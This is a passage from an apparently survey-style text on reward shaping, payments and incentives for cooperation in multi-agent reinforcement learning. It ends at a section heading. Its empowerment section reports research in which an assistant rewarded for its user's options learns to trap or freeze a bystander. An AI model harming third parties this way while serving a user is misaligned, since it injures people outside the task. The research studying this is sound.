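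In Cleanup, groups of five agents with a guilt penalty did much better than groups of ordinary learners, and two of the five consistently did a large share of the cleaning. This worked only if most of the group had the penalty. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that guilty agents are "quite exploitable". However, the same result would occur if guilty agents stopped cleaning when too few others helped, so it does not show that they ended up worse off than selfish partners.

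Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, where envy worked much better. One envious agent out of five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined agents that took too many. However, the group lost a great deal of reward to the fines. Envy did not help in Cleanup, where punishing an agent for eating does not make cleaning more attractive.

The penalties for falling behind and for getting ahead both seem to work partly by helping agents learn. Overharvesting causes harm long after the act, but it puts an agent ahead or behind immediately, so the penalty comes soon after the act. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. If the penalties worked only by changing the agents' long-run incentives, the benefit would not depend so heavily on timing.

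The formula does not distinguish between reducing envy by raising one's own reward and reducing it by lowering someone else's. In a smaller experiment, two agents collected apples in separate rooms, and the one with fewer could press a button that removed the other's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples.

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) later trained prosocial agents in the same two games, giving each agent its own reward plus a fraction of everyone else's. The best fraction was 0.85 in both games. These groups collected more reward in total than groups of ordinary learners, although Hughes and colleagues had argued that optimising the group's reward is ineffective because some agents become lazy.

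The rewards were very unequal, though. In Cleanup, every group with a total score above 20 had at least one agent without a positive score. Some agents received no apples, much like the cooperator in the dilemma's lopsided equilibria. This division of labour is sensible if the designer wants only the largest harvest, but if each agent represents a different person, the people whose agents get nothing have good reason to object.

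### Rewards for influencing others

Adding other agents' rewards to an agent's own requires access to those rewards. The main proposal of Jaques and colleagues avoids this by rewarding an agent for changing what others do. At each step, the agent compares another agent's action probabilities after its actual move with the average probabilities over the moves it could have made. The influence reward for agent $k$ is

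$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\text{KL}}\left[p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\,\big\|\,p(a_j \mid s_j)\right],$$

where $s_j$ is what agent $j$ observes and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the first distribution differs from the second. Suppose agent $j$ would go left or right with equal probability on average, but always goes left after agent $k$'s actual move. Agent $k$ then earns $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whether going left brings $j$ an apple or costs it one.

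Jaques and colleagues tested three versions in Cleanup and Harvest. In the first, agents influenced others through their actions. In the second, they sent messages and earned the influence reward only for those messages. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used those predictions to calculate its own influence. The table gives the total reward at the end of training. The inequity aversion scores come from the earlier study.

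| Added reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat ordinary learners in both games, but each beat inequity aversion in only one of them. Part of the gain came from other changes to the agents, such as letting them see one another's actions, but agents with those changes and no influence reward still collected less than agents with both.

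Even the total reward can be a misleading measure of cooperation. The researchers discarded runs of Harvest in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because those groups scored very well. The apples lasted longer with one fewer agent picking them.

In one Cleanup run, an influential agent moved only when it was chasing an apple. Agents that could not see the orchard could tell from the influential agent's movements whether apples had appeared. In a separate test, an agent could eat apples outside a box or open the box to release another agent. Ordinary learners opened the box in 0% of episodes, while agents rewarded for influencing others opened it in 88%. Releasing a trapped agent greatly changes what it does next, so the most influential action in this test was also helpful.

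Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true elsewhere. For example, an agent can also change what others do by blocking a corridor. Messages carry less of this risk because the listener learns how to act from its task reward alone and can ignore messages that do not help. This protection depends on repeated contact, since a sender that lies loses influence only if the listener meets it again. Agents that were influenced more by messages did earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, but this might also be because more capable agents make better use of messages.

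### Cooperation without agreed signals

An agent with a high altruism weight cooperates with everyone, including partners that exploit it. Du and colleagues argue that agents that meet strangers need to cooperate with partners that reciprocate and resist those that try to exploit them. Reputation is one way to tell the two kinds of partner apart, but the agents must then learn to interpret reputations the same way.

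*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) studied ten agents that met in random pairs. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Each agent carried a label, 0 or 1, which its partner could see. After every encounter, a central rule gave an agent label 1 if it had cooperated with a partner labelled 1 or defected against a partner labelled 0, and label 0 otherwise. Under this rule, an agent that cooperates only with partners labelled 1 always keeps label 1, so a group of such agents always cooperates.

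Models in which agents copy successful neighbours predict about 70% cooperation in this setting, but agents that used Q-learning on their own payoffs mostly ignored the labels and defected. Everyone defecting is an equilibrium even with a good labelling rule.

The researchers then added an introspective reward, which is the payoff an agent's policy would earn against a copy of itself with the same label. Two cooperating copies earn 4 each and two defecting copies earn nothing. With the best mix of real and imagined payoffs, cooperation rose to at most 75%. (The paper's formula and text disagree about which payoff the mixing weight multiplies, so the best mix is unclear.)

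Cooperation stopped there partly because the labels have no built-in meaning. An agent can cooperate only with 1s and defect against 0s, or do the reverse. The central rule always gives an agent that favours 0s the label 0, and a group of such agents cooperates as well as a group that favours 1s. The introspective reward cannot favour either type, because both cooperate with a copy that carries their own label. But when agents of different types meet, each sees the label it defects against, so both defect. If ten agents are split evenly between the two types, a random partner is of the same type only four times in nine.

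A few fixed agents that cooperated only with agents labeled 1 settled what the labels meant. Without the introspective reward, about 20% of the population had to be fixed agents for the group to cooperate reliably. With the reward, which made cooperation more attractive, 5% were enough for at least 90% cooperation. When the agents also had to assign the labels themselves, cooperation reached 80% only with the introspective reward and half the population fixed.

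*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) tested the introspective reward when agents do not know whether cooperation is worthwhile. Two agents each choose whether to put 4 coins into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor $f$ and divides it equally. If $f$ is above 2, contributing is best for everyone. If $f$ is between 1 and 2, both agents gain when both contribute, but each does better by keeping its own coins. If $f$ is below 1, contributing reduces the total number of coins. Agents observed $f$ with so much noise that they often could not tell these cases apart.

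| Factor $f$ | Cooperation without introspective reward | Cooperation with it | Effect of one contribution on the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.31 | −2 |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.45 | +2 |
| 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.78 | +10 |

The reward raised cooperation in all four games, including where contributing wasted coins. The observations were so noisy that agents could hardly have cooperated more where it helped the group without also doing so where it hurt. Across the four games, the group still gained overall, because the extra contributions at $f = 3.5$ earned it far more than those at $f = 0.5$ lost. If most games had a low $f$, the same reward would leave the group worse off.

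### An assistant that helps one person at another's expense

A designer of an assistant may not know what its user wants. One proposed solution is to reward the assistant for the user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect the future. In a state $s$, the standard definition is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A_T; S_T \mid s),$$

where $A_T$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $S_T$ is the state that follows, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reveals about the resulting state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. A person who stays in the same cell whatever they do has an empowerment of zero. If four different actions reliably lead to four different cells, it is 2 bits.

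An assistant rewarded for increasing a user's empowerment does not have to guess the user's goal and risk pursuing the wrong one. Earlier studies found that such assistants helped a single simulated user. Here the empowerment reward replaces the task reward during training, so the potential-based guarantees from earlier sections do not apply.

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a second person, the bystander. The user and the bystander are simulated people on a small grid who take the shortest available route to their goals. Their rewards are independent, and both can stand on the same goal square, so both can succeed. The user starts out trapped by boxes. The assistant does not know either person's goal and learns only from an estimate of the user's empowerment, calculated as if the user moved at random.

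The researchers built four example grids. The assistant could push and pull boxes in the first and only push them in the second. In the third, it had no body and could move any box, and in the fourth, it could also freeze the bystander for four time steps. They also tried three simpler measures of the user's options, such as the number of cells the user could reach. In all four grids and with all four measures, the assistant learned to increase the user's options while reducing the bystander's.

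In the first grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, where it blocked the bystander. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, and it could have pulled the box back afterwards, but its reward did not encourage either. In the fourth grid, the assistant froze the bystander more often as training went on. Bystanders are obstacles that a user moving at random might bump into, so keeping one still can increase the user's measured options.

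These grids were designed to contain bottlenecks, so they do not show how common the problem is. Yang and colleagues moved the key and goal positions in the first grid to create 110 variations, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box into place. All 110 variations share the same walls and boxes, so they are weak evidence about other layouts. The current version of the paper, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, uses 400 generated grids, and the empowerment reward harmed the bystander in 27% to 56% of them. The generator still searches for places where boxes can trap the user, so these percentages do not apply to arbitrary rooms.

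The current version also proves a condition for harm. Suppose the assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense more often than a reference assistant does. If the bystander's total loss from those extra choices exceeds any gains from the assistant's other behaviour, the bystander ends up disempowered. The proof does little more than add up losses and gains, and it does not predict how often an assistant will learn such actions. It is still a reason to examine bottlenecks, where one action can open a path for one person and close it for another.

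An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 variations where the original reward had caused harm, the joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less than with an assistant that served only the user. In an example layout from the current version, both people still did better than with an assistant that moved at random.

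The joint reward also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which becomes harder as more people enter the room. It also gives the user no priority over bystanders, although the assistant is there to help the user. Putting less weight on the bystander's empowerment would give the user some priority, but as in the prisoner's dilemma, too small a weight may leave the assistant's harmful choice unchanged.

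## Rewards that agents or designers pay to change others' behaviour

The altruistic and envious agents in the last section learned from rewards that a designer had rewritten. If agents belong to different owners, there may be no one with the power to do that. One agent can still reward another for behaving differently, and so can an outsider who cares about the result. The recipient then learns from a reward that someone else controls and can withdraw.

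### An agent that learns what to pay

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever, and the agent that pulls it loses 1. Neither agent's own task reward gives it a reason to pull the lever. If the agent at the door gave the other agent 2, the agent at the door would end up with 8 and the other with 1.

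The simplest design gives each agent an extra "send 2" action and leaves ordinary reinforcement learning to discover when to use it. This works poorly because the payer bears the cost at once, while the benefit appears only after the recipient has learned from the payment, usually many episodes later. The paper's method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), therefore separates paying from acting. Besides its policy, each agent has a second neural network, the incentive function. Its inputs are the agent's observation and the other agents' latest actions, and its output is a payment of zero or more to each of them. Training repeats four steps:

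1. All agents play an episode. Each one's reward is its task reward plus whatever the others pay it.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of that total.
3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies.
4. Each payer works out how different payments in the first episode would have changed its own task return in the second, and adjusts its incentive function accordingly.

The fourth step is an application of the chain rule. Let $\eta_i$ be the parameters of agent $i$'s incentive function, $\hat\theta_j$ the policy parameters of recipient $j$ after its update, and $J_i$ agent $i$'s task return in the second episode. Then

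$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\nabla_{\eta_i}\hat\theta_j\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i.$$

The first factor measures how a change in payments would have changed what $j$ learned, and the second measures how a change in $j$'s behaviour affects $i$'s return. The payer needs to know the recipients' policies and how they learn. In a decentralised version, agents estimated one another's policies from observed actions and still solved Escape Room, though more slowly.

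The cost of paying, multiplied by a weight, penalizes only the incentive function and is left out of the reward from which the payer's policy learns. Yang and colleagues found this weight hard to set. Payments shrink to zero before any agent has learned what they do if the weight is too large, and nothing discourages wasteful payments if it is zero.

They also analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. If agent 1 pays $\eta_C$ for cooperation and $\eta_D$ for defection, agent 2's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to $\eta_C - \eta_D - 1$. Since agent 1 always gains when agent 2 cooperates, its updates keep raising $\eta_C$ and lowering $\eta_D$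 until the gap exceeds 1 and cooperation becomes agent 2's best response whatever agent 1 does. Agent 2's payments affect agent 1 in the same way, so two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. The proof ignores the cost of paying, but paying would be worthwhile even at full cost, because a payment of slightly more than 1 brings in 2.

The 2020 experiments were consistent with the proof. Pairs of LIO agents came close to mutual cooperation in the dilemma. In Escape Room, their combined return approached the maximum, which was 9 with two agents and 8 with three agents when two had to pull the lever. Ordinary learners never achieved a positive return there, and learners with a "send reward" action succeeded only in some runs. In small versions of Cleanup with two agents, one cleaned the river while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. These pairs collected far more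 than pairs with the inequity penalties described in the last section.

The incentive function could become less accurate once a partner's behaviour had settled. At several checkpoints in the first 35,000 episodes of Cleanup, the apple eater gave clearly more reward for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes it rewarded misses too, probably because its own partner had stopped missing and the incentive function was no longer being trained to distinguish the two.

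### When the payments stop

In another test, Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner that could not pay. The LIO agent learned to defect while paying its partner to cooperate, which gave them task payoffs of 0 and −3 respectively. Both could still benefit, because their total of −3 is better than the −4 from mutual defection, and a partner paid more than 1 per round does better than the −2 it would earn by defecting. But this depends on the LIO agent continuing to pay, and Yang and colleagues warn that preventing agents from misusing payments to exploit others remains an open problem.

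Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, measured such exploitation. It compares the return an agent gets when others can pay it, payments included, with the return it would get as an independent learner:

$$e_i = \max\left(0,\; G_i^{\text{independent}} - G_i^{\text{paid}}\right).$$

Chelărescu lowered the prize in Escape Room from 10 to 1.1. With this prize, independent learners learn to stay where they are and earn 0. With LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever in return for rewards from the other, which eventually stopped giving them. The first agent kept pulling the lever for a reward of −1, which gives an exploitation score of about 1, while the second took the prize.

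This outcome is not an equilibrium of the task, since the unpaid worker could raise its return from −1 to 0 by staying put. The payer profited because its partner was slow to unlearn what the payments had taught it, so longer training might have ended the arrangement. The score also depends heavily on how well independent learners do. With the original prize of 10, two independent learners both rush to the closed door and lose 1 each, so a worker that pulls the lever without pay is no worse off than an independent learner and gets a score of zero.

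As a remedy, Chelărescu gave agents an action that rejects all incoming payments, although the sender still bears the cost. This ended both exploitation and cooperation, and both agents stayed at the start. Because the prize was small, only a narrow range of payments could suit both agents. The worker needs at least 1, and the other agent can afford at most 1.1. Rejection also has the same timing problem as a "send 2" action, because an agent gives up reward now for a better policy much later. Chelărescu suggested that recipients should look ahead through the learning process, as payers do, but did not test this.

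In Cleanup, the apple eater paid the cleaner and ended up worse off than an independent learner. After payments, the cleaner's return reached about 100 and the apple eater's fell to −60, compared with about 5 each for independent learners. Whenever the apple eater tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cooperating. The apple eater probably overpaid because Chelărescu kept the settings of Yang and colleagues, which gave the cost of paying a weight of 0.0001 in Cleanup. With that weight, a payment of 2 counts as a cost of 0.0002 when the incentive function is updated, so training did very little to discourage overpaying.

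### Gifts that disappear during training

Unlike LIO, gifting does not need a model of how others learn. Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup introduced it in 2020 as an ordinary action in which the giver loses exactly what the others gain. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) studied how it affects coordination. In a one-round game, an agent always receives less reward for a move with a gift than for the same move without one. They use this to prove that no pure-strategy equilibrium includes a gift, and that every pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when gifting is added. Like potential-based shaping, gifting can therefore change which equilibrium agents reach without changing the set of pure-strategy equilibria.

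In their stag hunt, two agents that hunt together get a reward of 2 each, and an agent that forages gets 1. An agent that hunts alone gets a negative reward, which varies between versions of the game. Agents can give each other rewards of 10 at a time. The table shows how often 1,024 runs of deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, ended with everyone hunting.

| Reward for hunting alone | Setting | Without gifts | With gifts |
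|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Two agents, one round | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | Two agents, one round | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | Two agents, one round | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| −6 | Three agents, one round | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| −6 | Four agents, one round | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| −6 | Two agents, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most when hunting alone carried a large penalty, and did slight harm when it did not. Most runs still ended with agents foraging. In a sample run that started with frequent gifts and ended in joint hunting, the agents stopped giving gifts along the way.

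Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to gifts reducing the risk that recipients take by hunting. This explanation is incomplete for the one-round game. The recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift does not change the difference in payoff between the two choices. In the paper's mathematical analysis, where agents follow exact gradients, received gifts cancel out of the recipient's update.

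The remaining explanation is that giving lowers the giver's own reward. An agent that often gives away 10 has a low average return, so hunting without a gift and foraging without a gift both look better than average. The gradient strengthens each of them in proportion to how often the agent already chooses it. An agent that mostly hunts can therefore move further towards hunting even when foraging would earn it more. Deep Q-learning follows a different update rule, so this explanation fits the analysis better than it fits the results in the table. An experiment in which the giver loses 10 but nobody receives it would show whether the recipient matters. The recipient may well matter in the ten-round game, because an agent sees its partner's last move and can make its gift depend on that move.

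### Payments that follow the scale of the task reward

The size of the payment needed depends on the task reward, which may change during training or use as demand shifts, sensors wear out or designers revise their specifications. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, presented at the AAMAS conference, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) show how these changes make fixed payments fail and propose a replacement called Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE).

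Their main example of a fixed payment is a method in which agents acknowledge one another's cooperation with tokens worth $x$. (Its abbreviation is also MATE, but it is unrelated to the method of that name in an earlier section.) In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, tokens change the payoffs to $3 + 2x$ for each of two cooperators, $5 - x$ for a lone defector and $x$ for its victim, while two defectors still get 1 each. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if $x$ is at least 2/3, and against a defector if $x$ is at least 1. In general, the token must satisfy

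$$x \geq \max\left\{P - S,\; \frac{T - R}{3}\right\},$$

where $T$ is the task payoff of a lone defector, $R$ that of mutual cooperators, $P$ that of mutual defectors and $S$ that of a lone cooperator.

A token of 1 is just enough here. If all task rewards grow tenfold, the dilemma is the same but the token needed rises to 10. With tokens still worth 1, an agent facing a cooperator gets 32 for cooperating and 49 for defecting, so defection is again the better choice. If task rewards shrink, a token of 1 is more than enough, but as Altmann and colleagues point out, incentives can then become too strong relative to the task. Normalising the rewards, a common way to handle changes of scale, does not solve the problem, because it keeps the size of the learning updates steady but does not change the ratio between token and task reward.

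DRIVE has no fixed payment. After each step, an agent whose reward was at least as good as it expected reports that reward to its neighbours. A neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward in the current stretch of training and the reported one. The reporting agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If agent $i$ reports a reward of $u_i$ and its only neighbour has averaged $\bar u_j$, agent $i$ learns from

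$$u_i + (\bar u_j - u_i) = \bar u_j,$$

provided the neighbour has not made a report of its own. The agent that did well thus learns from its neighbour's average instead of its own success. With several neighbours, DRIVE uses the lowest difference, so the worst-off neighbour counts.

Suppose one agent always defects and the other always cooperates. The defector reports 5. The cooperator, which has averaged 0, replies with −5, and the exchange swaps their payoffs.

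| Outcome | Task payoffs | Payoffs after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 5 and 0 | 0 and 5 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Cooperating is now better than defecting, both against a cooperator (3 versus 0) and against a defector (5 versus 1). If all rewards grow tenfold, so do the differences, and cooperating is still better.

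The full swap requires sustained defection. If the two agents have cooperated so far and the partner has averaged 3, a single defection leaves the defector with 3, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. The exchange therefore removes the incentive to defect but doesn't penalize defection. The proof that DRIVE withstands changing rewards also assumes that every agent's rewards change by the same scale and offset, so it doesn't cover cases where only one agent's rewards change, such as a single robot with a failing sensor.

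Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in a game where agents can take coins that belong to others, and in a version of Harvest with twelve agents. They trained each method 20 times per setting. With unchanging rewards, DRIVE and the token method were about equally good in the coin and apple games. The researchers then changed the task rewards during training in four ways:

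- steady growth to five times the original scale
- decay to about 2% of it
- a scale that started at ten times the original and rose in steps
- irregular swings that sometimes brought the scale close to zero

DRIVE kept its level of cooperation under the first three changes. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped when rewards almost vanished, but it later recovered. The token method remained effective only in Harvest under steady growth, and elsewhere it sometimes did worse than learners without incentives. LIO remained effective in the four-agent coin game, but its performance deteriorated in the other games.

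The researchers did not retune the other methods, so the comparison tests robustness rather than each method's best performance. In their prisoner's dilemma, the token of 1 was exactly at the threshold, so any increase in the rewards would make it too small.

DRIVE also relies on honest reports. A defector that stays silent keeps its 5. In the two-player dilemma it gives up nothing by doing so, because mutual cooperators transfer nothing, although Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent loses the benefits of the exchange. If agents can choose whether to report, defecting in silence earns more than cooperating and the dilemma returns. An agent can also gain by lying. Between two cooperators, a false reply of −5 would raise the liar's reward from 3 to 8 and lower the other's to −2. The guarantee therefore holds only if someone can make the agents follow the protocol, which makes DRIVE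 less suited to agents with different owners than its use of transfers between peers might suggest.

### A reward too large for trust

DRIVE adjusts its payments automatically, whereas a fixed reward has to be set by the designer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games* that setting a generous reward to be safe can backfire. They simulated 90,000 players on a grid, half of them trustors and half trustees. A trustor can keep 1 unit or invest it. If it invests, the trustee receives 3 units and either returns a fixed fraction or keeps everything. A trustor that invests can also pay a little extra, which gives the trustee a reward if it returns the money.

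With a return of 60% and a cost of 0.1 to the trustor, the share of trustees that returned the money was highest at a reward of 2, where every trustor invested and offered the reward. At a reward of 6, all trustors still invested, but only about 63% of trustees returned the money. Above 6, some trustors stopped investing.

A bigger reward benefits the trustee but not the trustor that pays for it. A trustor that invests without offering a reward saves the 0.1 it would cost and still profits from trustees that others have made trustworthy. The layout of the grid suggests why small rewards limit this free-riding. Each trustee plays with four trustors, and if all of them invest, returning the money costs it $4 \times 1.8 = 7.2$. With a reward of 2, returning the money is worthwhile only if all four trustors offer the reward, so a trustor that free-rides soon stops getting money back. If the reward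 is above 7.2, one trustor offering it is enough, and the other three can free-ride. As free-riding spreads, some trustees are left with no trustor offering a reward and keep the money, and their trustors then do better by not investing.

Lowering the cost to trustors of giving a reward did not always help either. With a return of 50%, trustors offered rewards most often when the cost was close to the most they could afford.

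These players are an evolving population that copies the strategies of more successful neighbours in the same role. They do not use reinforcement learning, so the peak at 2 does not predict the best payment for a group of learning agents. The same free-riding could still arise among learning agents wherever several of them benefit from behaviour that only one pays for.

### A promise that is never paid

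An outsider can sometimes change a game's outcome by promising payments that it never has to make. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) considers an outsider who cannot change the rules or impose fines but can promise payments that depend on what the players do. In the paper's example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent that uses a provider alone gets a value of 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one, and sharing a provider halves its value to each agent. The outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. These promises make the fast provider the better choice for agent 1 and the slow provider the better choice for agent 2, whatever the other agent does. The agents therefore choose different providers, and the outsider owes neither payment.

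The same idea works in the stag hunt from the first section. Suppose the designer promises 3.5 to an agent that hunts stag alone, which would otherwise earn nothing. Hunting stag then earns 4 with a partner and 3.5 without one, both more than the 3 for a hare. Both agents therefore hunt stag, and the designer pays nothing. The first section's bonus of 2 for every stag hunter would cost the designer 4 per round when both hunt stag, and both agents hunting hare would still be an equilibrium.

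Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the minimum payment needed to secure a chosen outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. This payment is zero for any equilibrium of a finite game and positive for any other outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator could gain 2 by defecting, so securing mutual cooperation costs 4 per round. Mutual cooperation raises the players' combined task payoff by the same amount, from 2 to 6.

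The theorem assumes that the payer can observe what the players do, and that the players know about the promise and believe it. A reinforcement learner learns only from the rewards it receives, so the promise of 3.5 affects it only after it has hunted stag alone and been paid. If both agents start by choosing at random, one of them hunts stag alone in half the rounds, and the designer pays 1.75 per round on average. The payments shrink as the agents learn, but continue as long as the agents explore. If each agent still picks hare 5% of the time, the designer pays about 0.33 per round on average.

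Once exploration ends, the reward log of the final play contains only 4s, with no record of the incentive that decided the outcome. Withdrawing the promise at that point would not change the trained pair's behaviour, because hunting stag together is an equilibrium of the task itself. But if someone took the log as evidence that the task reward is enough and trained a new pair on that reward alone, both agents would probably learn to hunt hare.

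## Shaping rewards learned while the agents learn

The incentives in DRIVE changed during training, but a fixed formula set them. A neural network can instead learn an auxiliary reward from the agents' experience while the agents learn from that reward. The designer then doesn't have to choose the bonuses, but the agents' current behaviour affects which behaviour is rewarded later.

### A reward trained on rankings

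It is often easier to tell which of two attempts went better than to tell which step deserves the credit. Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, built a single-agent method on this idea. It stores the agent's trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and ranks pairs of them by how much task reward they collected. A neural network assigns a reward to each step. Let $\hat R(\tau)$ be the discounted sum of these learned rewards along trajectory $\tau$. The model's probability that $\tau_1$ is better than $\tau_2$ then has the same form as the one *MARS-RA* used to compare robots:

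$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_1)} + e^{\hat R(\tau_2)}}.$$

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the rankings. If the better trajectory has a learned total of 2 and the worse one a total of 1, the model gives the correct order a probability of 73%, and further training widens the gap. The agent then learns from the network's rewards alone and collects new trajectories, and the process repeats.

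The rankings constrain only each trajectory's total reward. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network can fit the rankings equally well by spreading the reward over a trajectory or by putting all of it on the last step. The method therefore relies on the network to pick out steps that good trajectories have in common.

Memarian and colleagues tested their learned reward on six simulated robots learning to move, with a simulator that gave the task reward only every 20 steps. On all six, agents with the learned reward improved faster than agents that learned from the delayed reward. On five, they learned about as efficiently as agents with a hand-designed reward at every step.

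With several agents, the same behaviour can rank high or low depending on what the others do. Suppose the supplier in Forced Coordination leaves an onion on the counter. If the cook uses it, the pair may deliver a soup, but if the cook ignores it, the onion is worth nothing. A network that receives only the supplier's observations and actions may be unable to tell the two cases apart. The typical result also changes during training, as the cook learns to use onions it mostly ignored at first.

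*ARMS* (Elie Abboud and Oren Gal, 2026) extends ranking to this setting. Its method, Automatic Reward-shaping in Multi-agent Systems (ARMS), ranks each agent's trajectories by that agent's own task reward. In the experiments, all agents share one reward network, which receives a single agent's local observation and action. The network's output replaces the task reward, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply, and Abboud and Gal prove a different one.

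### What the equilibrium theorem requires

The theorem assumes a deterministic environment and fixes the policies of all agents except agent $i$. If the learned reward and the task reward rank all of agent $i$'s available trajectories in the same order, agent $i$ has the same best responses under both rewards. If the rankings match for every agent and every choice of the other agents' policies, the Nash equilibria are also the same.

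The proof reduces agent $i$'s problem to a single-agent one. Partners may react to what they observed earlier, so the proof adds their observation histories to the state. When nothing is random, each deterministic policy of agent $i$ leads to exactly one trajectory from a given start. The best policy is the one whose trajectory ranks highest, so two rewards that rank trajectories the same way have the same best policy.

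This argument holds only if partners always act the same way in the same situation, but the agents in the experiments sample their actions from a probability distribution. With such partners, the best action depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. In the first section's stag hunt, a lone stag hunter gets 0, a hare hunter 3 and each of two stag hunters 4, so stag is the better choice when the partner hunts stag more than 75% of the time. Raising the 4 to 100 lowers that threshold to 3%, and raising the 3 to 3.9 instead lifts it to 97.5%, though neither change alters the order of the rewards. The outcomes where both hunt stag or both hunt hare remain equilibria, but the equilibrium in which both randomise moves, and so does the range of starting policies that lead to stag.

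*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies the same limit for single agents. When the environment is random, a noiseless ranking carries too little information. Noisy rankings can carry more. If a judge makes more mistakes when two trajectories are close in value, the error rate indicates how far apart they are. ARMS computes its rankings directly from the reward, so it gets only the order.

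The condition is also hard to satisfy without losing the benefit of shaping. Adding a step that earns no task reward to a trajectory does not change its rank under the task reward. It must not change its rank under the learned reward either, so the step must earn zero there too. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward which orders trajectory fragments of every length correctly must be zero wherever the task reward is zero, so it would be as sparse as the reward it was meant to replace. Requiring the correct order only for complete trajectories that begin in a starting state leaves more freedom, including for potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state.

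ARMS compares 16-step segments from 256-step episodes, rather than all fragments or complete trajectories. In the main experiments, the task reward arrives every 20 steps, so if segments start at random points, one in five contains no task reward. A segment may also get credit for earlier behaviour. If an agent walks well for 19 steps and then stands still, the segment that begins at step 20 includes the reward for the walk and ranks above a segment of steady walking that falls between two rewards. Such errors may partly average out, since agents that walk well before a segment often walk well during it, but they rule out an exact match.

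Finally, the network has to learn from the trajectories that the agents happen to produce. Checking that a joint policy is an equilibrium requires knowing what each agent would earn by deviating alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that data covering only the equilibrium are not enough to find an approximate one, but data that also cover every one-agent deviation are. They then trained Overcooked agents on fixed sets of 960 ranked trajectories. With trajectories from expert pairs only, the average return was 3.4. Replacing a quarter of them with random play raised it to 35.3, and replacing another quarter with trajectories from experts paired with a weaker partner raised it to 221.8. In a simple navigation task, however, all the datasets did about equally well.

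*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proves a related guarantee for a method in which every agent has its own evaluator, which can be a person or a program. If the learned rewards match the evaluators' preferences perfectly, maximising the sum of those rewards yields an equilibrium of the true team reward. But the proof assumes that each evaluator prefers a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change helps the team. A designer who could guarantee that would already have solved much of the credit allocation problem.

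### More reward, few goals reached

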